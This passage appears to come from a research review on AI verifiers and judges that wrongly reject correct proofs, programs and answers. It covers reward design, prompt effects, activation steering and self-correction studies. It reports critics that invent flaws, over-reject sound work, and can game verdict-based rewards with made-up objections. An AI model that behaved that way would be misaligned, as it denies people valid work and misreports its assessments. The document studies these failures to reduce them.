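DeepSeek therefore rewarded the model for both tasks, with a weight of 0.76 on the proof's score and 0.24 on the self-assessment. The model receives the self-assessment reward only if the score it gives its proof is close to the verifier's and the flaws it describes are real. A model that writes a worthless proof and correctly explains what is wrong with it receives 0.24, but it receives nothing if it calls the proof correct. A model that writes a perfect proof and invents a flaw in it receives 0.76 instead of 1. Because most of the reward comes from the proof, the best strategy is to find real flaws and fix them before answering.

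### More correct work in the training data

*DeepSeekMath-V2* does not report how often the verifier faulted correct proofs, before or after meta-verification. Kong and colleagues measured this for a verifier they built in July 2026 from a smaller open model, Intern-S2-Preview-35B. They trained one version with a reward for verdicts alone and another with a reward that also covered the explanation, then modified the second version further.

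Their meta-verifier's task was easier than DeepSeek's because it could compare each explanation with an expert's analysis of the same proof. It could also penalise errors the verifier had overlooked, whereas DeepSeek's judged only the flaws the verifier reported. The results are for 94 held-out proofs, and each row from the fourth onwards adds to the one above it.

| Verifier | False alarms | Misses |
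|---|---|---|
| Before training | 23.9% | 48.4% |
| Rewarded for the verdict | 34.5% | 32.7% |
| Rewarded for verdict and reasons | 33.9% | 27.9% |
| With more expert-labelled proofs, mostly flawed | 43.2% | 20.2% |
| With about 1,200 repaired, correct proofs | 18.6% | 23.0% |
| Accepting a proof only if eight passes all accept it | 20.6% | 15.0% |

Rewarding the verifier's reasons reduced misses by about five percentage points but left false alarms almost unchanged. With so few proofs, part of that reduction could be chance. Adding correct proofs to the training data greatly reduced false alarms. Researchers tend to select difficult, error-prone proofs for expert labelling, so a verifier trained on them learns mostly from flawed work and rejects proofs too readily. Kong and colleagues corrected this by having models repair flawed proofs using the experts' suggestions and keeping the repairs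 that other strong models accepted.

Yang and colleagues saw an extreme case of the same problem. They rewarded their verifier only for correct verdicts, but about 75% of the solutions in its training data were wrong. It soon learned to call nearly every solution wrong, since that verdict was usually correct. Training on equal numbers of right and wrong solutions fixed this. So rewarding both kinds of correct verdict equally doesn't prevent false alarms if correct solutions are rare in the training data.

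The last row of the table is also relevant to DeepSeek's automatic labels. If false alarms had been independent from one pass to the next, requiring eight acceptances would have raised their rate from the 18.6% in the row above to about 81%. It rose to only 20.6%, so the verifier must have faulted largely the same correct proofs every time. Repeating an analysis does little to expose such mistakes, and two matching objections may be the same mistake made twice. DeepSeek's procedure relies on the meta-verifier to catch them, but DeepSeek eventually trained a single model to do both jobs, which makes the meta-verifier's checks more likely to repeat the verifier's mistakes.

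Stronger models' false alarms were mostly nitpicks. Of the 95 valid proofs that GPT-5.5 rejected in the full test, Kong and colleagues attribute 94 to excessive strictness, such as treating a conventional omission or a harmless choice of notation as a serious error. A meta-verifier that checks only whether the flaw exists would accept many of these objections, because the proof really did omit something.

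Before any training as a verifier, Intern-S2 rejected only 17 valid proofs but accepted 251 flawed ones, while GPT-5.5 accepted 112 flawed ones. On the benchmark's score for verdicts alone, GPT-5.5 scored 76.0 and Intern-S2 scored 55.0. Yet their error rates give both models a d′ of about 1.4, so they were about equally good at telling valid proofs from flawed ones and differed mainly in how much evidence they needed before objecting. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Intern-S2, because Kong and colleagues chose test proofs on which its own verdicts varied.

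### A game against an error-maker

Another way to train a critic is to set it against a model that tries to deceive it. In *SPC* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a "sneaky generator" replaces a correct step in a math solution with a subtly wrong one. The critic receives +1 and the generator −1 if the critic detects the error, and the rewards are reversed if it doesn't.

The generator could cheat by making a harmless change, so the program tests each altered step, without needing human labels. Another model completes the solution several times from the original step and several times from the altered one. The altered step enters the game only if the model succeeds in at least 75% of its attempts from the original and in none from the altered version.

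Every step in the game is wrong, so a critic that objected to everything would win every round. To prevent this, Chen, Zhang and colleagues mix correct steps, taken from correct solutions, into the critic's training data. The critic earns a positive reward for accepting a correct step and a negative reward for faulting it, so a false alarm is penalised like a miss. The researchers had also trained the initial critic on equal numbers of correct and incorrect steps.

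After two rounds, the critic's average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 77.7% on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in mathematical reasoning, and from 71.0% to 75.8% on another set of human-labelled steps. Accuracy alone does not show how much of the gain came from fewer false alarms.

The reward depends on the critic's verdict, so the critic can earn it by rejecting an altered step for an invented reason, just as DeepSeek's first verifier could. The labels may also be imperfect, because a solution can reach the right answer despite a bad step, and a critic would then be penalized for correctly objecting to that step.

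### Rewarding the critic for the revised answer

A critic could also be rewarded for its effect on another model's answers. In *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, October 2025), an "actor" model answers a question, the critic comments, and the actor revises its answer. The final answer is easy to check, so it seems natural to reward the critic when the revision is correct. The paper tested three rewards of this kind on grade-school math problems.

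| Original answer → revised answer | Revised answer is correct | Improvement | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong → right | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Right → right | 1 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Wrong → wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Right → wrong | 0 | −1 | 0 |

The first two rewards made the critic too conservative. It caused fewer right-to-wrong flips but did not lead to many more corrections of wrong answers. The third reward made it too aggressive, so it led to more corrections but right-to-wrong flips did not really fall.

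The table explains much of this. The "improvement" reward subtracts the original answer's score from the first reward. The critic cannot influence that score, so both rewards favour the same critiques. The "correction" reward gives only a fifth as much for preserving a right answer as for correcting a wrong one. If the actor keeps its answer when the critic approves, and an objection is as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, the critic should object under the first two rewards when it is more than 50% sure that the answer is wrong. Under the third, the threshold falls to one sixth (about 17%).

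None of these rewards depends on whether the critique is true. The critic loses no reward for inventing a flaw that the actor ignores, and it earns full reward if the invented flaw happens to make the actor correct a wrong answer. Xi and colleagues found that each reward made the critic better at judging either correct or incorrect answers and worse at judging the other kind, which is what a change of threshold would produce.

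Their remedy is to train the critic in two stages. The first stage rewards it only for judging correctly whether the original answer is right. This made its verdicts more accurate on both correct and incorrect answers, so it must have become better at telling them apart. The second stage rewards the critic mainly for a correct revision, with a smaller reward for correct verdicts and a penalty for drifting from its first-stage behaviour.

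In the results below, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 served as both actor and critic. CTRL, an earlier method, rewards the critic based on the revised answer.

| Critic | MATH: final answers correct | MATH: verdicts correct | AQuA: final answers correct | AQuA: verdicts correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.7% | – | 63.4% | – |
| Trained by imitation | 51.8% | 67.6% | 59.5% | 68.7% |
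| CTRL | 53.9% | 71.4% | 65.0% | 71.7% |
| Critique-RL | 58.4% | 85.2% | 65.8% | 78.1% |

On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra problems, the actor got fewer answers right with critiques from the critic trained by imitation than with no critiques at all. Critique-RL's verdicts were much more accurate, but its critiques raised the actor's accuracy by only 2.4 percentage points over having no critic.

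The improvement did not transfer well to TheoremQA, a harder test outside the training data. With a stronger reasoning model as the actor, 21.6% of the original answers were right. The imitation-trained critic judged 24.4% of them correctly, little better than if it had approved every answer. Critique-RL judged 51.1% correctly, but a critic that rejected every answer would have scored 78.4%.

Yet revision with the imitation-trained critic raised the share of correct answers to 29.8%. The actor seems to have benefited from a second attempt even when the critic had misjudged the first. If so, a correct revision is weak evidence of a good critique, and a critic rewarded for correct revisions will often get credit for the actor's work.

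### False alarms in a training reward

Even a low rate of false alarms can make a critic useless as a source of reward. *RLVP* (2026) compares two ways of penalising a model for breaking rules during a task, in a setting where all of its attempts fail. One uses a fixed program to check the rule, and the other uses a critic built from the same model. The critic caught every violation that the program caught, but it also flagged about 6% of cases that had none. Training worked on every run with the program and had no effect with the critic. A frozen copy of the critic failed in the same way, so the paper attributes the failure to the false alarms rather than to changes in the critic during training.

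That effect is surprisingly large, because the formula in *Checking the Checkers* implies that random false alarms would have weakened the learning signal by only 6%. The critic probably faulted some kinds of acceptable behaviour more often than others, which an average error rate would not show.

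## Code judges that reject correct programs

OpenAI and DeepSeek trained critic models to find fault. Many organisations instead simply prompt a general-purpose model to review work. Such a judge is not rewarded for objecting, but the wording of its prompt can still change how readily it objects.

Jin and Chen showed five models a short description of a programming task and a Python function, and asked whether the function met the description. The models saw no tests and could not run the code. The over 700 tasks came from three public benchmarks, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. Each task had a correct solution and a version with a known bug, so the researchers could count false alarms and misses on the same tasks. In one buggy program, a loop that counts the digits of a number stops when the number reaches 12 instead of 0.

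### Asking for an explanation and a fix

Each model judged the programs under three prompts:

- The verdict-only prompt asks for a yes or no.
- The explanation prompt asks for a yes or no, followed by a short explanation.
- The full prompt asks for a yes or no and, if the answer is no, an explanation and a corrected program.

The longer prompts ask for the verdict before the explanation, and a language model writes its answer in order. Unless the model reasons privately beforehand, its explanation comes too late to affect the verdict, so any change in the verdict must come from the request itself.

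The table gives the results on HumanEval, which has 164 tasks. Each cell shows the false-alarm rate, then the miss rate.

| Judge | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% / 2.4% | 58.5% / 0% | 73.2% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% / 2.4% | 34.1% / 1.2% | 36.0% / 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% / 8.5% | 23.2% / 7.3% | 34.1% / 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% / 17.1% | 86.6% / 6.7% | 84.1% / 6.1% |
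| Mistral Small 3.1 24B | 35.9% / 6.7% | 31.1% / 14.6% | 48.8% / 4.9% |

On HumanEval, GPT-4o rejected 43 correct programs under the verdict-only prompt and 120 under the full prompt, while the number of buggy programs it accepted fell from 4 to 0. On MBPP, the number of correct programs it rejected rose from 184 (35.9%) to 451 (87.9%), and the number of buggy programs it accepted fell from 19 to almost none. The full prompt seems to have lowered GPT-4o's threshold for objecting. Its d′ on HumanEval, a measure of how well it tells correct programs from buggy ones, is about 2.6 with the verdict-only prompt and 2.1 with the full prompt (after the usual correction for a rate of exactly zero). That drop is unreliable because GPT-4o accepted so few buggy programs, but the results don't show that the longer prompt made it a better judge.

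Under the full prompt, GPT-4o rejected 77 more correct HumanEval programs and caught 4 more bugs. The increase in wrong rejections was smaller for the other two proprietary models. Claude rejected 16 more correct programs and caught 3 more bugs, and Gemini rejected 14 more and caught 5 more.

Even these smaller shifts are uncertain. Jin and Chen later reported a second set of results for the full prompt, as the baseline for another experiment. In that set, Gemini's false-alarm rate on HumanEval was 25.0%, so its shift disappeared, while Claude's was 46.0%, which would double its shift. GPT-4o's rate was 70.7%, close to the original figure.

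The pattern had exceptions. Asking Mistral for an explanation made it more lenient on HumanEval and MBPP. On QuixBugs, which has only 40 tasks, Llama did worse than chance under the full prompt, rejecting 77.5% of the correct programs and 70% of the buggy ones.

None of the five models is at the frontier any longer, so these error rates are a poor guide to current reviewers.

### If one program in ten is buggy

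Half of the programs in the experiment had bugs. Suppose GPT-4o instead reviewed 1,000 programs, only 100 of them with bugs, and had the same error rates as on HumanEval. Under the verdict-only prompt it would reject about 98 buggy programs and 236 correct ones, so 29% of its rejections would be right. Under the full prompt it would reject all 100 buggy programs and 659 correct ones, so only 13% of its rejections would be right. If a judge rejected every program, 10% of its rejections would be right.

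The extra strictness would catch two or three more bugs but raise more than 400 additional false alarms, so it would be worthwhile only if a missed bug were over 170 times as harmful as a false alarm. For Claude and Gemini, the share of rejections that were correct would fall less, from 28% or 29% to about 23%.

Under the full prompt, GPT-4o accepted no buggy HumanEval programs, so its acceptances would be highly reliable. A team could test only the programs GPT-4o rejected, but that would still be about three quarters of them.

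### What the judges said was wrong

Across all five models, the two prompts that asked for explanations produced 4,190 false rejections with stated reasons. Jin and Chen sorted each into one category by its main complaint.

| Stated reason | Share of false rejections |
|---|---|
| "Logic error": the algorithm is wrong or lacks a step | 48.2% |
| The program breaks a requirement that the description does not contain | 14.1% |
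| The program mishandles a boundary, such as "less than" against "at most" | 13.2% |
| The judge misread the description | 11.7% |
| All other reasons | 12.8% |

The "logic error" complaints were often too vague to check, with no example of an input that would give the wrong output. Complaints about style, speed and numerical precision were rare, even combined, perhaps partly because the full prompt tells the judge to ignore indentation errors and missing type hints (notes on what kind of data a function expects).

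Most of these complaints were therefore hallucinated flaws, at least as the benchmarks define correctness. In the study by Kong and colleagues, by contrast, nearly all of GPT-5.5's false alarms on mathematical proofs were nitpicks. Perhaps stronger judges invent fewer errors, so most of their remaining false alarms are nitpicks, but the two studies also differ in subject and prompt.

When GPT-4o evaluated its own explanations, it found 61 cases in which the explanation contradicted the verdict. In 93% of them, the judge had rejected the program and then described it as correct. This is what one would expect if the prompt had changed the verdict before the judge produced a reason for it. Gemini tended to do the opposite, accepting programs and then listing defects in them.

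Jin and Chen also compared the explanations for correct rejections with the known bugs. GPT-4o's explanations nearly always described the right symptom, such as a wrong output, but named the right type of bug only 58% to 71% of the time, depending on the benchmark. The bug-type measure may be too harsh. In the published example of a mismatch, the digit-counting program, the judge quotes the faulty condition and explains that the loop should run until the number reaches 0, but its diagnosis counts as wrong because it calls the bug "missing logic" when the label is "value misuse".

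### Running the proposed fix

Under the full prompt, a judge that rejects a program also has to supply a corrected version. Jin and Chen used this to check the rejections. Their filter runs the original program and the proposed fix on the benchmark's tests, and on extra tests that GPT-4o wrote from the task description. It then applies these rules:

- If both programs pass and give the same outputs, the fix changed nothing that matters, and the filter accepts the original.
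- If the original passes and the fix fails, the fix has introduced a bug, and the filter accepts the original.
- If the original fails and the fix passes, the rejection stands.
- If both fail, the extra tests may be wrong. The filter falls back on the benchmark's own tests and lets the judge reconsider up to twice, with the failed tests in view. If that settles nothing, the rejection stands.

| Judge | HumanEval: false alarms | HumanEval: misses | MBPP: false alarms | MBPP: misses |
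|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.7% → 23.2% | 0% → 1.8% | 88.7% → 40.0% | 0% → 0.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.0% → 8.7% | 1.9% → 3.1% | 61.2% → 27.2% | 5.3% → 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.0% → 5.8% | 7.8% → 6.4% | 30.1% → 10.2% | 11.1% → 10.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.3% → 27.4% | 4.9% → 6.1% | 90.8% → 23.6% | 1.5% → 1.7% |
| Mistral Small | 50.0% → 16.5% | 3.7% → 5.5% | 74.1% → 43.5% | 4.3% → 4.7% |

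The filter removed more than half of the false alarms in nearly every case and added few misses. However, asking GPT-4o for an explanation and a fix, then running tests on the result, produced about as many false alarms as asking only for a verdict, which had given rates of 26.2% on HumanEval and 35.9% on MBPP. Claude and Llama ended up well below their verdict-only rates.

A more basic problem is that the filter does not address the original question of how well models judge code when there are no tests. The benchmark's correct solutions pass its tests by design, so anyone who has those tests could run them and accept every correct program without a judge.

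One part of the method could still help in ordinary code review, because comparing the outputs of the original program and the fix doesn't require knowing the right output. If the two programs agree on a wide range of inputs, the judge's complaint probably has nothing to do with what the program does, though a complaint about speed or readability could still be valid.

### Are some of the rejections fair?

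A short task description can allow more than one correct program. In the digit-counting task, for example, if the correct solution loops until the number reaches 0, it finds no digits in the number 0. A judge that rejected it for this reason would have a reasonable objection, even though the benchmark counts the solution as correct. Jin and Chen acknowledge that a benchmark's solution may represent only one of several valid readings of the task.

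The results give this objection some support. MBPP usually describes a task in a single sentence, while HumanEval often adds examples, and all five models rejected more correct programs on MBPP under the verdict-only prompt. Some of the stated reasons could also be fair. An extra requirement may be one that most programmers would expect, and a boundary complaint can depend on whether "between 1 and 10" includes 10.

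However, vague descriptions do not easily explain the effect of the prompts. GPT-4o saw the same descriptions and programs each time, but it rejected 77 more correct HumanEval programs when the prompt required an explanation and a fix. Jin and Chen consider it possible that the longer prompt made it read the descriptions more strictly. That would make the rejections less irrational, but a programmer would still have to re-examine 77 more working programs.

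The filter can partly test whether a judge rejected a program because it read the description differently, since such a judge should propose a fix that behaves differently. The rejection can be defended as another reading of the task if the fix failed the benchmark's tests, but not if it behaved exactly like the original. Jin and Chen report only the total number of reversals, so the size of each group is unknown.

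Someone would have to read a sample of the rejections to settle the matter. The closest evidence comes from mathematics. In the hand-checked sample from Mazaheri and Mazaheri, described earlier, 8 of Ministral's 50 false alarms were defensible. Seven of those 8 were among the 20 complaints about logic, and none were among the 21 about arithmetic or algebra. One of the 50 complaints described a calculation as correct but faulted its handling of units. If the same share of GPT-4o's 120 false alarms were defensible, about 100 would not be, but that is a guess based on a different model and subject.

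### Accounts of checking and repair

Text that accompanies the work can also shift a judge's threshold. In the September 2026 experiment by Chen and colleagues, described earlier, AI reviewers rejected more good restaurant recommendations when the recommending system gave a detailed account of its own checking. In one task, a user wants an inexpensive French restaurant in Nashville with good food and service. The detailed account goes through these criteria one at a time and states that each is met. The most susceptible reviewer, Qwen3-Next-80B, rejected 58% of correct recommendations that came with no account and 96% of those with the most elaborate one.

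The researchers had two models classify the reasons given for all 934 false alarms, and checked a sample against the judgements of two people. When the review excerpts did not name the restaurant, about 60% of the reasons were that the AI reviewer could not tell which restaurant an excerpt described. That complaint disappeared once the excerpts named the restaurant. In roughly half of the remaining false alarms, the excerpts left one of the criteria unconfirmed, and the AI reviewer treated "not proven" as "wrong". Such rejections became more common as the account grew more detailed, perhaps because each additional claim gave the reviewer one more thing it could not confirm.

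A code judge without tests can rarely prove that a program is right. Some of the vague "logic errors" may have started when the judge failed to confirm that the program worked.

Confidence scores would not be a reliable way to detect these mistakes. Qwen3-Next-80B's confidence averaged 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it correctly accepted one. Gemma-3-27B's confidence, however, was about 16 points lower when it was wrong.

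Earlier work in the same conversation can make a judge more lenient. In the August 2026 experiment by Mazaheri and Mazaheri, a finished example of checking and repair reduced false alarms by 2.8 to 11.5 percentage points compared with an unrelated exchange of the same length. The judges also caught slightly fewer errors, but that drop was smaller (0.3 to 1.6 points with the main wording). But Gemma-4-31B, which the researchers had excluded because it barely responded to instructions to be strict or lenient, raised slightly more false alarms after the example.

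Ministral became even more lenient when the example contained a real error and its correction, though one might expect a model that has just found an error to be more suspicious of the next solution.

This seems to conflict with the results on code, where asking for a fix made judges stricter, but the code judges gave their verdict before the repair, while the math verifiers gave theirs after it. Mazaheri and Mazaheri also tested telling a verifier about a future repair. Qwen3.6-27B's false alarm rate was about 3 points higher when it had to repair the solution only if it reported an error than when it had to make a repair in any case, which is the opposite of what would be expected if it were avoiding work. The full prompt for code has the same condition, since it asks for a fix only if the verdict is no.

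Reasoning before the verdict made a much larger difference, cutting false alarms from 18.5% to 6.3% for Qwen3.6-27B and from 23.2% to 5.9% for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The code judges had to give their verdicts first, so their results are weak evidence of how a judge would do if it worked through the program before deciding.

### Changing strictness inside the model

Researchers can also change a judge's strictness without changing the text it reads. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues did this in *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (May 2026) by altering a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. Their verifiers checked math solutions step by step, usually with one paragraph for each step.

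The researchers noticed that a verifier often seemed to write its paragraph to justify a verdict it had already reached. One verifier rejected a correct calculation of a rectangle's area on the grounds that the diagram did not make clear which side was which. The researchers suspected that the verdict was already present in the activations at the paragraph break, before the verifier wrote about the step.

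To test this, they collected flawed solutions that the same verifier sometimes accepted and sometimes correctly rejected. They averaged its activations at the break before each correct rejection, did the same for each mistaken acceptance, and subtracted the second average from the first. The difference, d, is a direction in which the verifier becomes stricter. During later checks, they replaced the activations h at every paragraph break with

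h′ = ‖h‖ · (h + αd) / ‖h + αd‖,

where α sets the strength of the change and the rest of the formula keeps the overall size of the activations the same. They found a direction for leniency in the same way, from correct solutions that the verifier sometimes accepted and sometimes rejected.

With Qwen3-8B, the strict direction reduced the number of flawed solutions that the verifier passed as correct by up to 33.3%, and the lenient direction reduced false alarms by up to 56.5%. These are the best results from many combinations of layer and strength, so a setting chosen in advance would probably do worse. The effect was strongest around layer 22 of 36. The verifier's explanations changed along with its verdicts. When made stricter, it calculated that (x − 16 + 100) − 25 is x + 59, after previously accepting x + 44.

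Applying one direction everywhere reduces one kind of mistake and increases the other, much as a strict prompt does. On Hard2Verify, a set of competition problems, a prompt telling Qwen3-8B to be more critical raised the share of errors the model located from 12.8% to 18.0%, but also raised false alarms from 6.0% to 21.4%.

Zhou and colleagues therefore added a small classifier that reads the model's activations and estimates whether the solution is correct. Their method, VerifySteer, makes the verifier stricter if the solution is probably wrong, more lenient if it is probably right, and leaves uncertain cases alone. It also skips paragraph breaks where the activations already point in the right direction. With FARE-20B, a model trained for evaluation, VerifySteer raised the share of errors located on Hard2Verify from 28.5% to 37.3% and lowered false alarms from 23.8% to 19.0%. Changing the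 threshold alone could not improve both. The verifier's activations evidently contained information about correctness that its written verdicts did not fully reflect.

### Judges that mostly err by accepting

Unlike the code judges, the math verifiers that Zhou and colleagues tested more often erred by accepting flawed solutions than by rejecting correct ones. On Hard2Verify, Llama-3.3-70B accepted 88.1% of the correct solutions but located the error in only 4.4% of the flawed ones. Zhou and colleagues cite several other studies in which verifiers accepted too much, particularly when checking their own work or that of a stronger model.

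*SLMJury* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, June 2026) compared 16 small models, with up to 14 billion parameters, as judges of answers to questions in mathematics, science and general reasoning. The three most accurate judges also erred mostly by accepting wrong answers, which accounted for 60% to 65% of their mistakes.

How a judge's mistakes split between accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones depends on how many of the answers were wrong. If a quarter of 1,000 answers were wrong (an invented share), a judge that accepted 65 wrong answers and rejected 40 right ones would have accepted 26% of the wrong answers and rejected only about 5% of the right ones. That is a much greater imbalance than the 65 to 40 split suggests.

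Some of the apparent misses may be the scoring program's mistakes, though. The program marks an answer wrong if it cannot find a final answer in the text, so a judge that reads the text correctly and accepts the answer appears to have missed an error. The top three judges had almost identical accuracy on some tests, such as 79.4%, 79.4% and 79.5% on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning. Errors in the answer key would produce that pattern, but so would questions that all three judges find hard.

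The task was also easier than judging code from a description, because each judge could see the correct answer and mainly had to compare. Llama 3.1 8B gave the right verdict on 86.8% of these answers when it replied with a single word. On MBPP, it had rejected about three quarters of the correct programs under a similarly brief prompt. How often it objects evidently depends a great deal on whether it has a correct answer to check against.

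Instructions could push some of these judges towards objecting even when they could see the answer. Laddha and colleagues gave Phi-4-mini a "strict" persona and let it reason at length, and its accuracy fell from 87.6% to 75.7% because it began to doubt correct answers. The same persona lowered its accuracy by less than two points when it had to answer in at most ten tokens (a few words). Under the same limit, the "lenient" persona lowered Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy by ten points because the model accepted wrong answers with plausible reasoning. Qwen3-14B's accuracy, also under that limit, varied by less than a tenth of a point across all six personas.

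## Models that review their own correct answers

In 2023, many researchers hoped that a model could improve its answers by criticising them itself, without a separate reviewer. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, and early results looked good. One method raised accuracy by about 7 percentage points on grade-school math problems and about 15 on common-sense questions.

In October 2023, Huang, Chen and colleagues traced these gains to information that a model would not have in ordinary use (*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*). Without that information, self-review made the answers worse.

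### The 2023 experiment

The researchers used the same kinds of questions as the earlier work: 1,319 math word problems (GSM8K), 1,221 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA), and 100 questions that require combining several facts (HotpotQA). GPT-3.5 answered all of them. The other models answered random samples of 200 from each of the two larger sets. Each test had three steps:

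1. The model answers the question.
2. The model reviews its answer. The original instruction was "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer."
3. The model answers again, using the problems it found.

A second round repeated the last two steps. The original instruction presupposes problems in the answer, so GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2 received a neutral one telling them to assume the answer could be correct or incorrect.

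| Model | Test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 | CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | GSM8K | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4-Turbo | CommonSenseQA | 84.0% | 81.5% | 83.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | GSM8K | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |
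| Llama-2 70B | CommonSenseQA | 64.0% | 37.5% | 36.5% |

On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three quarters of the time. When it changed an answer, it more often went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. On CommonSenseQA, its accuracy fell by 34 points over two rounds, so it must have changed at least 415 right answers to wrong ones, or 45% of those it started with, and more if it also corrected any wrong answers.

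One GSM8K problem asks how much Terry spends on yogurt in 30 days if he eats two a day and four cost $5. GPT-3.5 correctly answered $75. When told to find problems with its answer, it worked out the same daily cost of $2.50, but multiplied it by 15 instead of 30 and changed its answer to $37.50. In another case, it correctly answered that a thrust with a sharp sword would cause a puncture wound. It then objected that fencing swords are usually blunted, although the question said the sword was sharp, and changed its answer to "competition".

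Milder instructions reduced accuracy less in some cases. When told to verify whether its answer was correct and explain why, GPT-4-Turbo lost only half a percentage point on GSM8K, or one question in 200. With the same wording, Llama-2 fell to 58.0% on GSM8K after one round, compared with 43.5% under the harsher instruction, but it fell to 24.0% on CommonSenseQA. None of the instructions raised any model's accuracy above that of its first answers.

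### Stopping at the right answer

The earlier studies had compared each answer with the answer key and stopped the process as soon as the model was right. When Huang and colleagues did the same, the gains returned. GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K and from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA.

With this rule, the model never reviews a right answer, so it can't spoil one, and accuracy can't fall. Even random guessing would raise the score on a multiple-choice test. CommonSenseQA has five options per question, so a program that replaced each wrong answer with a random untried option would find the right one within two attempts half the time. That would have raised GPT-3.5's score to 87.9%, nearly as high as self-correction did.

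Huang and colleagues found a different flaw in a writing task, in which a model had to use 20 to 30 given words. The first prompt did not clearly say that every word was required, but the review prompt asked which ones were missing. With these prompts, self-correction raised the share of words used from 53.0% to 61.1%. Stating the requirement in the first prompt raised it to 81.8% without any review. Reviewing those drafts then lowered it to 75.1%.

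Self-review also takes extra computation, since one round requires three responses. An older version of GPT-3.5 improved from 76.7% to 82.5% on GSM8K when it answered each question three times independently and took the majority answer.

### Fixing and breaking

Let a be the accuracy of the first answers, f the share of wrong answers that a review fixes, and b the share of right answers that it breaks. The change in accuracy is then

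(1 − a)·f − a·b.

Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and its reviews fix 20% of its wrong answers and make 5% of its right answers wrong. Reviewing adds 4 percentage points to its accuracy (0.2 × 0.2) and subtracts 4 (0.8 × 0.05), so accuracy stays the same. If the model is right 95% of the time and the other rates don't change, reviewing adds 1 point and subtracts 4.75, so accuracy falls by 3.75 points.

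Reviewing improves accuracy only if a is below f/(f + b), where a is the model's initial accuracy, f is the fraction of its wrong answers that it fixes, and b is the fraction of its right answers that it makes wrong. A model that starts at 95% and fixes a fifth of its errors benefits only if it spoils fewer than about 1.1% of its right answers. A review procedure that helps a weak model can therefore harm a better one, even if the better model is no more likely to reject a right answer.

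*MatSciBench* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in college-level materials science. Five models without extended reasoning, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3, reviewed their own answers to 1,025 questions. They changed 342 right answers to wrong ones and 233 wrong answers to right ones, which lowered overall accuracy by 2.1 percentage points. Accuracy fell by 2.6 points on easy questions, where more of the first answers were right, and by 1.1 points on hard ones.

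In 69.6% of the cases where a correct answer became wrong, the model had criticised the correct answer and replaced it. In another 8.7%, a nitpick about rounding or precision led the model to make excessive changes. When a wrong answer stayed wrong, the model had usually just repeated it.

### Finding an error and correcting it

A model may fail to fix an answer because it can't find the error or because it can't correct it. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested the two abilities separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by Google's PaLM 2 to tasks such as sorting words and tracking swapped objects. For most tasks, at least three non-experts looked for the first mistake in each solution, and they almost always agreed.

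The models did much worse. GPT-4, the best of five, correctly located the mistake or said there was none in only 52.9% of cases. Models also faulted more of the error-free solutions when they had to judge each step instead of the whole solution, and more still when they had to write out their reasoning about each step. Tyen and colleagues suggest this happens because each extra check gives a model another chance to find fault.

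The researchers then gave PaLM 2 the true location of its first mistake. The model rewrote that step, making up to eight attempts to produce a different one, and continued from there. This corrected between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task. Rewriting a randomly chosen step corrected only 5% to 22%, so most of the improvement depended on knowing where the mistake was.

Even with the true location, PaLM 2 spoiled up to 11% of the right answers. Some solutions contain a real mistake but still reach the right answer. In one, PaLM 2 left a word out of its sorted list and then put it back in the right place in the next step. Pointing out the omission would be a valid objection, but acting on it could still lead to a wrong answer. (These rates are rough, since most tasks had only 45 right answers.)

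For the task with swapped objects, Tyen and colleagues calculated that this method would raise an accuracy of 50% to 68.6% but lower an accuracy of 99% to 92.8%. By the formula above, the method stops helping once the starting accuracy reaches about 87%, even though it is always given the true location of any mistake.

Some later reasoning models are also poor at finding their own errors. In *RiddleBench* (2025), a logic puzzle test, QwQ 32B correctly judged its own flawed reasoning only 17.3% of the time, compared with 44.1% for another model's. DeepSeek's proof-writing model similarly judged its own faulty proofs correct. Models this lenient correct few of their mistakes, but they are also less likely to change right answers.

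A model can fix an error without noticing it. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that Claude detected only 10% of its errors on a set of math problems but corrected 29% when it revised its answers, presumably because it sometimes did better on a second attempt. The paper suggests that stronger models make "deeper" errors that are harder to correct, since GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its errors and DeepSeek only 16.7%. But DeepSeek got 94% of the 500 problems right, so its percentage is based on about 30 errors, of which it corrected five.

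### Asking for criticism in the answering prompt

A prompt can also ask a model to be critical while it writes its first answer. In the latest revision of *Knowing When to Critique*, Hou, Chang and colleagues (2025) added the sentence "Distinguish trick questions if needed" to eight prompting methods for GPT-3.5 and tested them on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

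Accuracy fell with all eight methods. Self-Refine, in which the model repeatedly criticises and rewrites its answer, dropped from 75.9% to 18.2%, and ordinary step-by-step reasoning dropped from 70.4% to 60.2%. Hou and colleagues conclude that the model overcorrects sound answers because the instruction applies to every question, whether or not the answer needs correcting.

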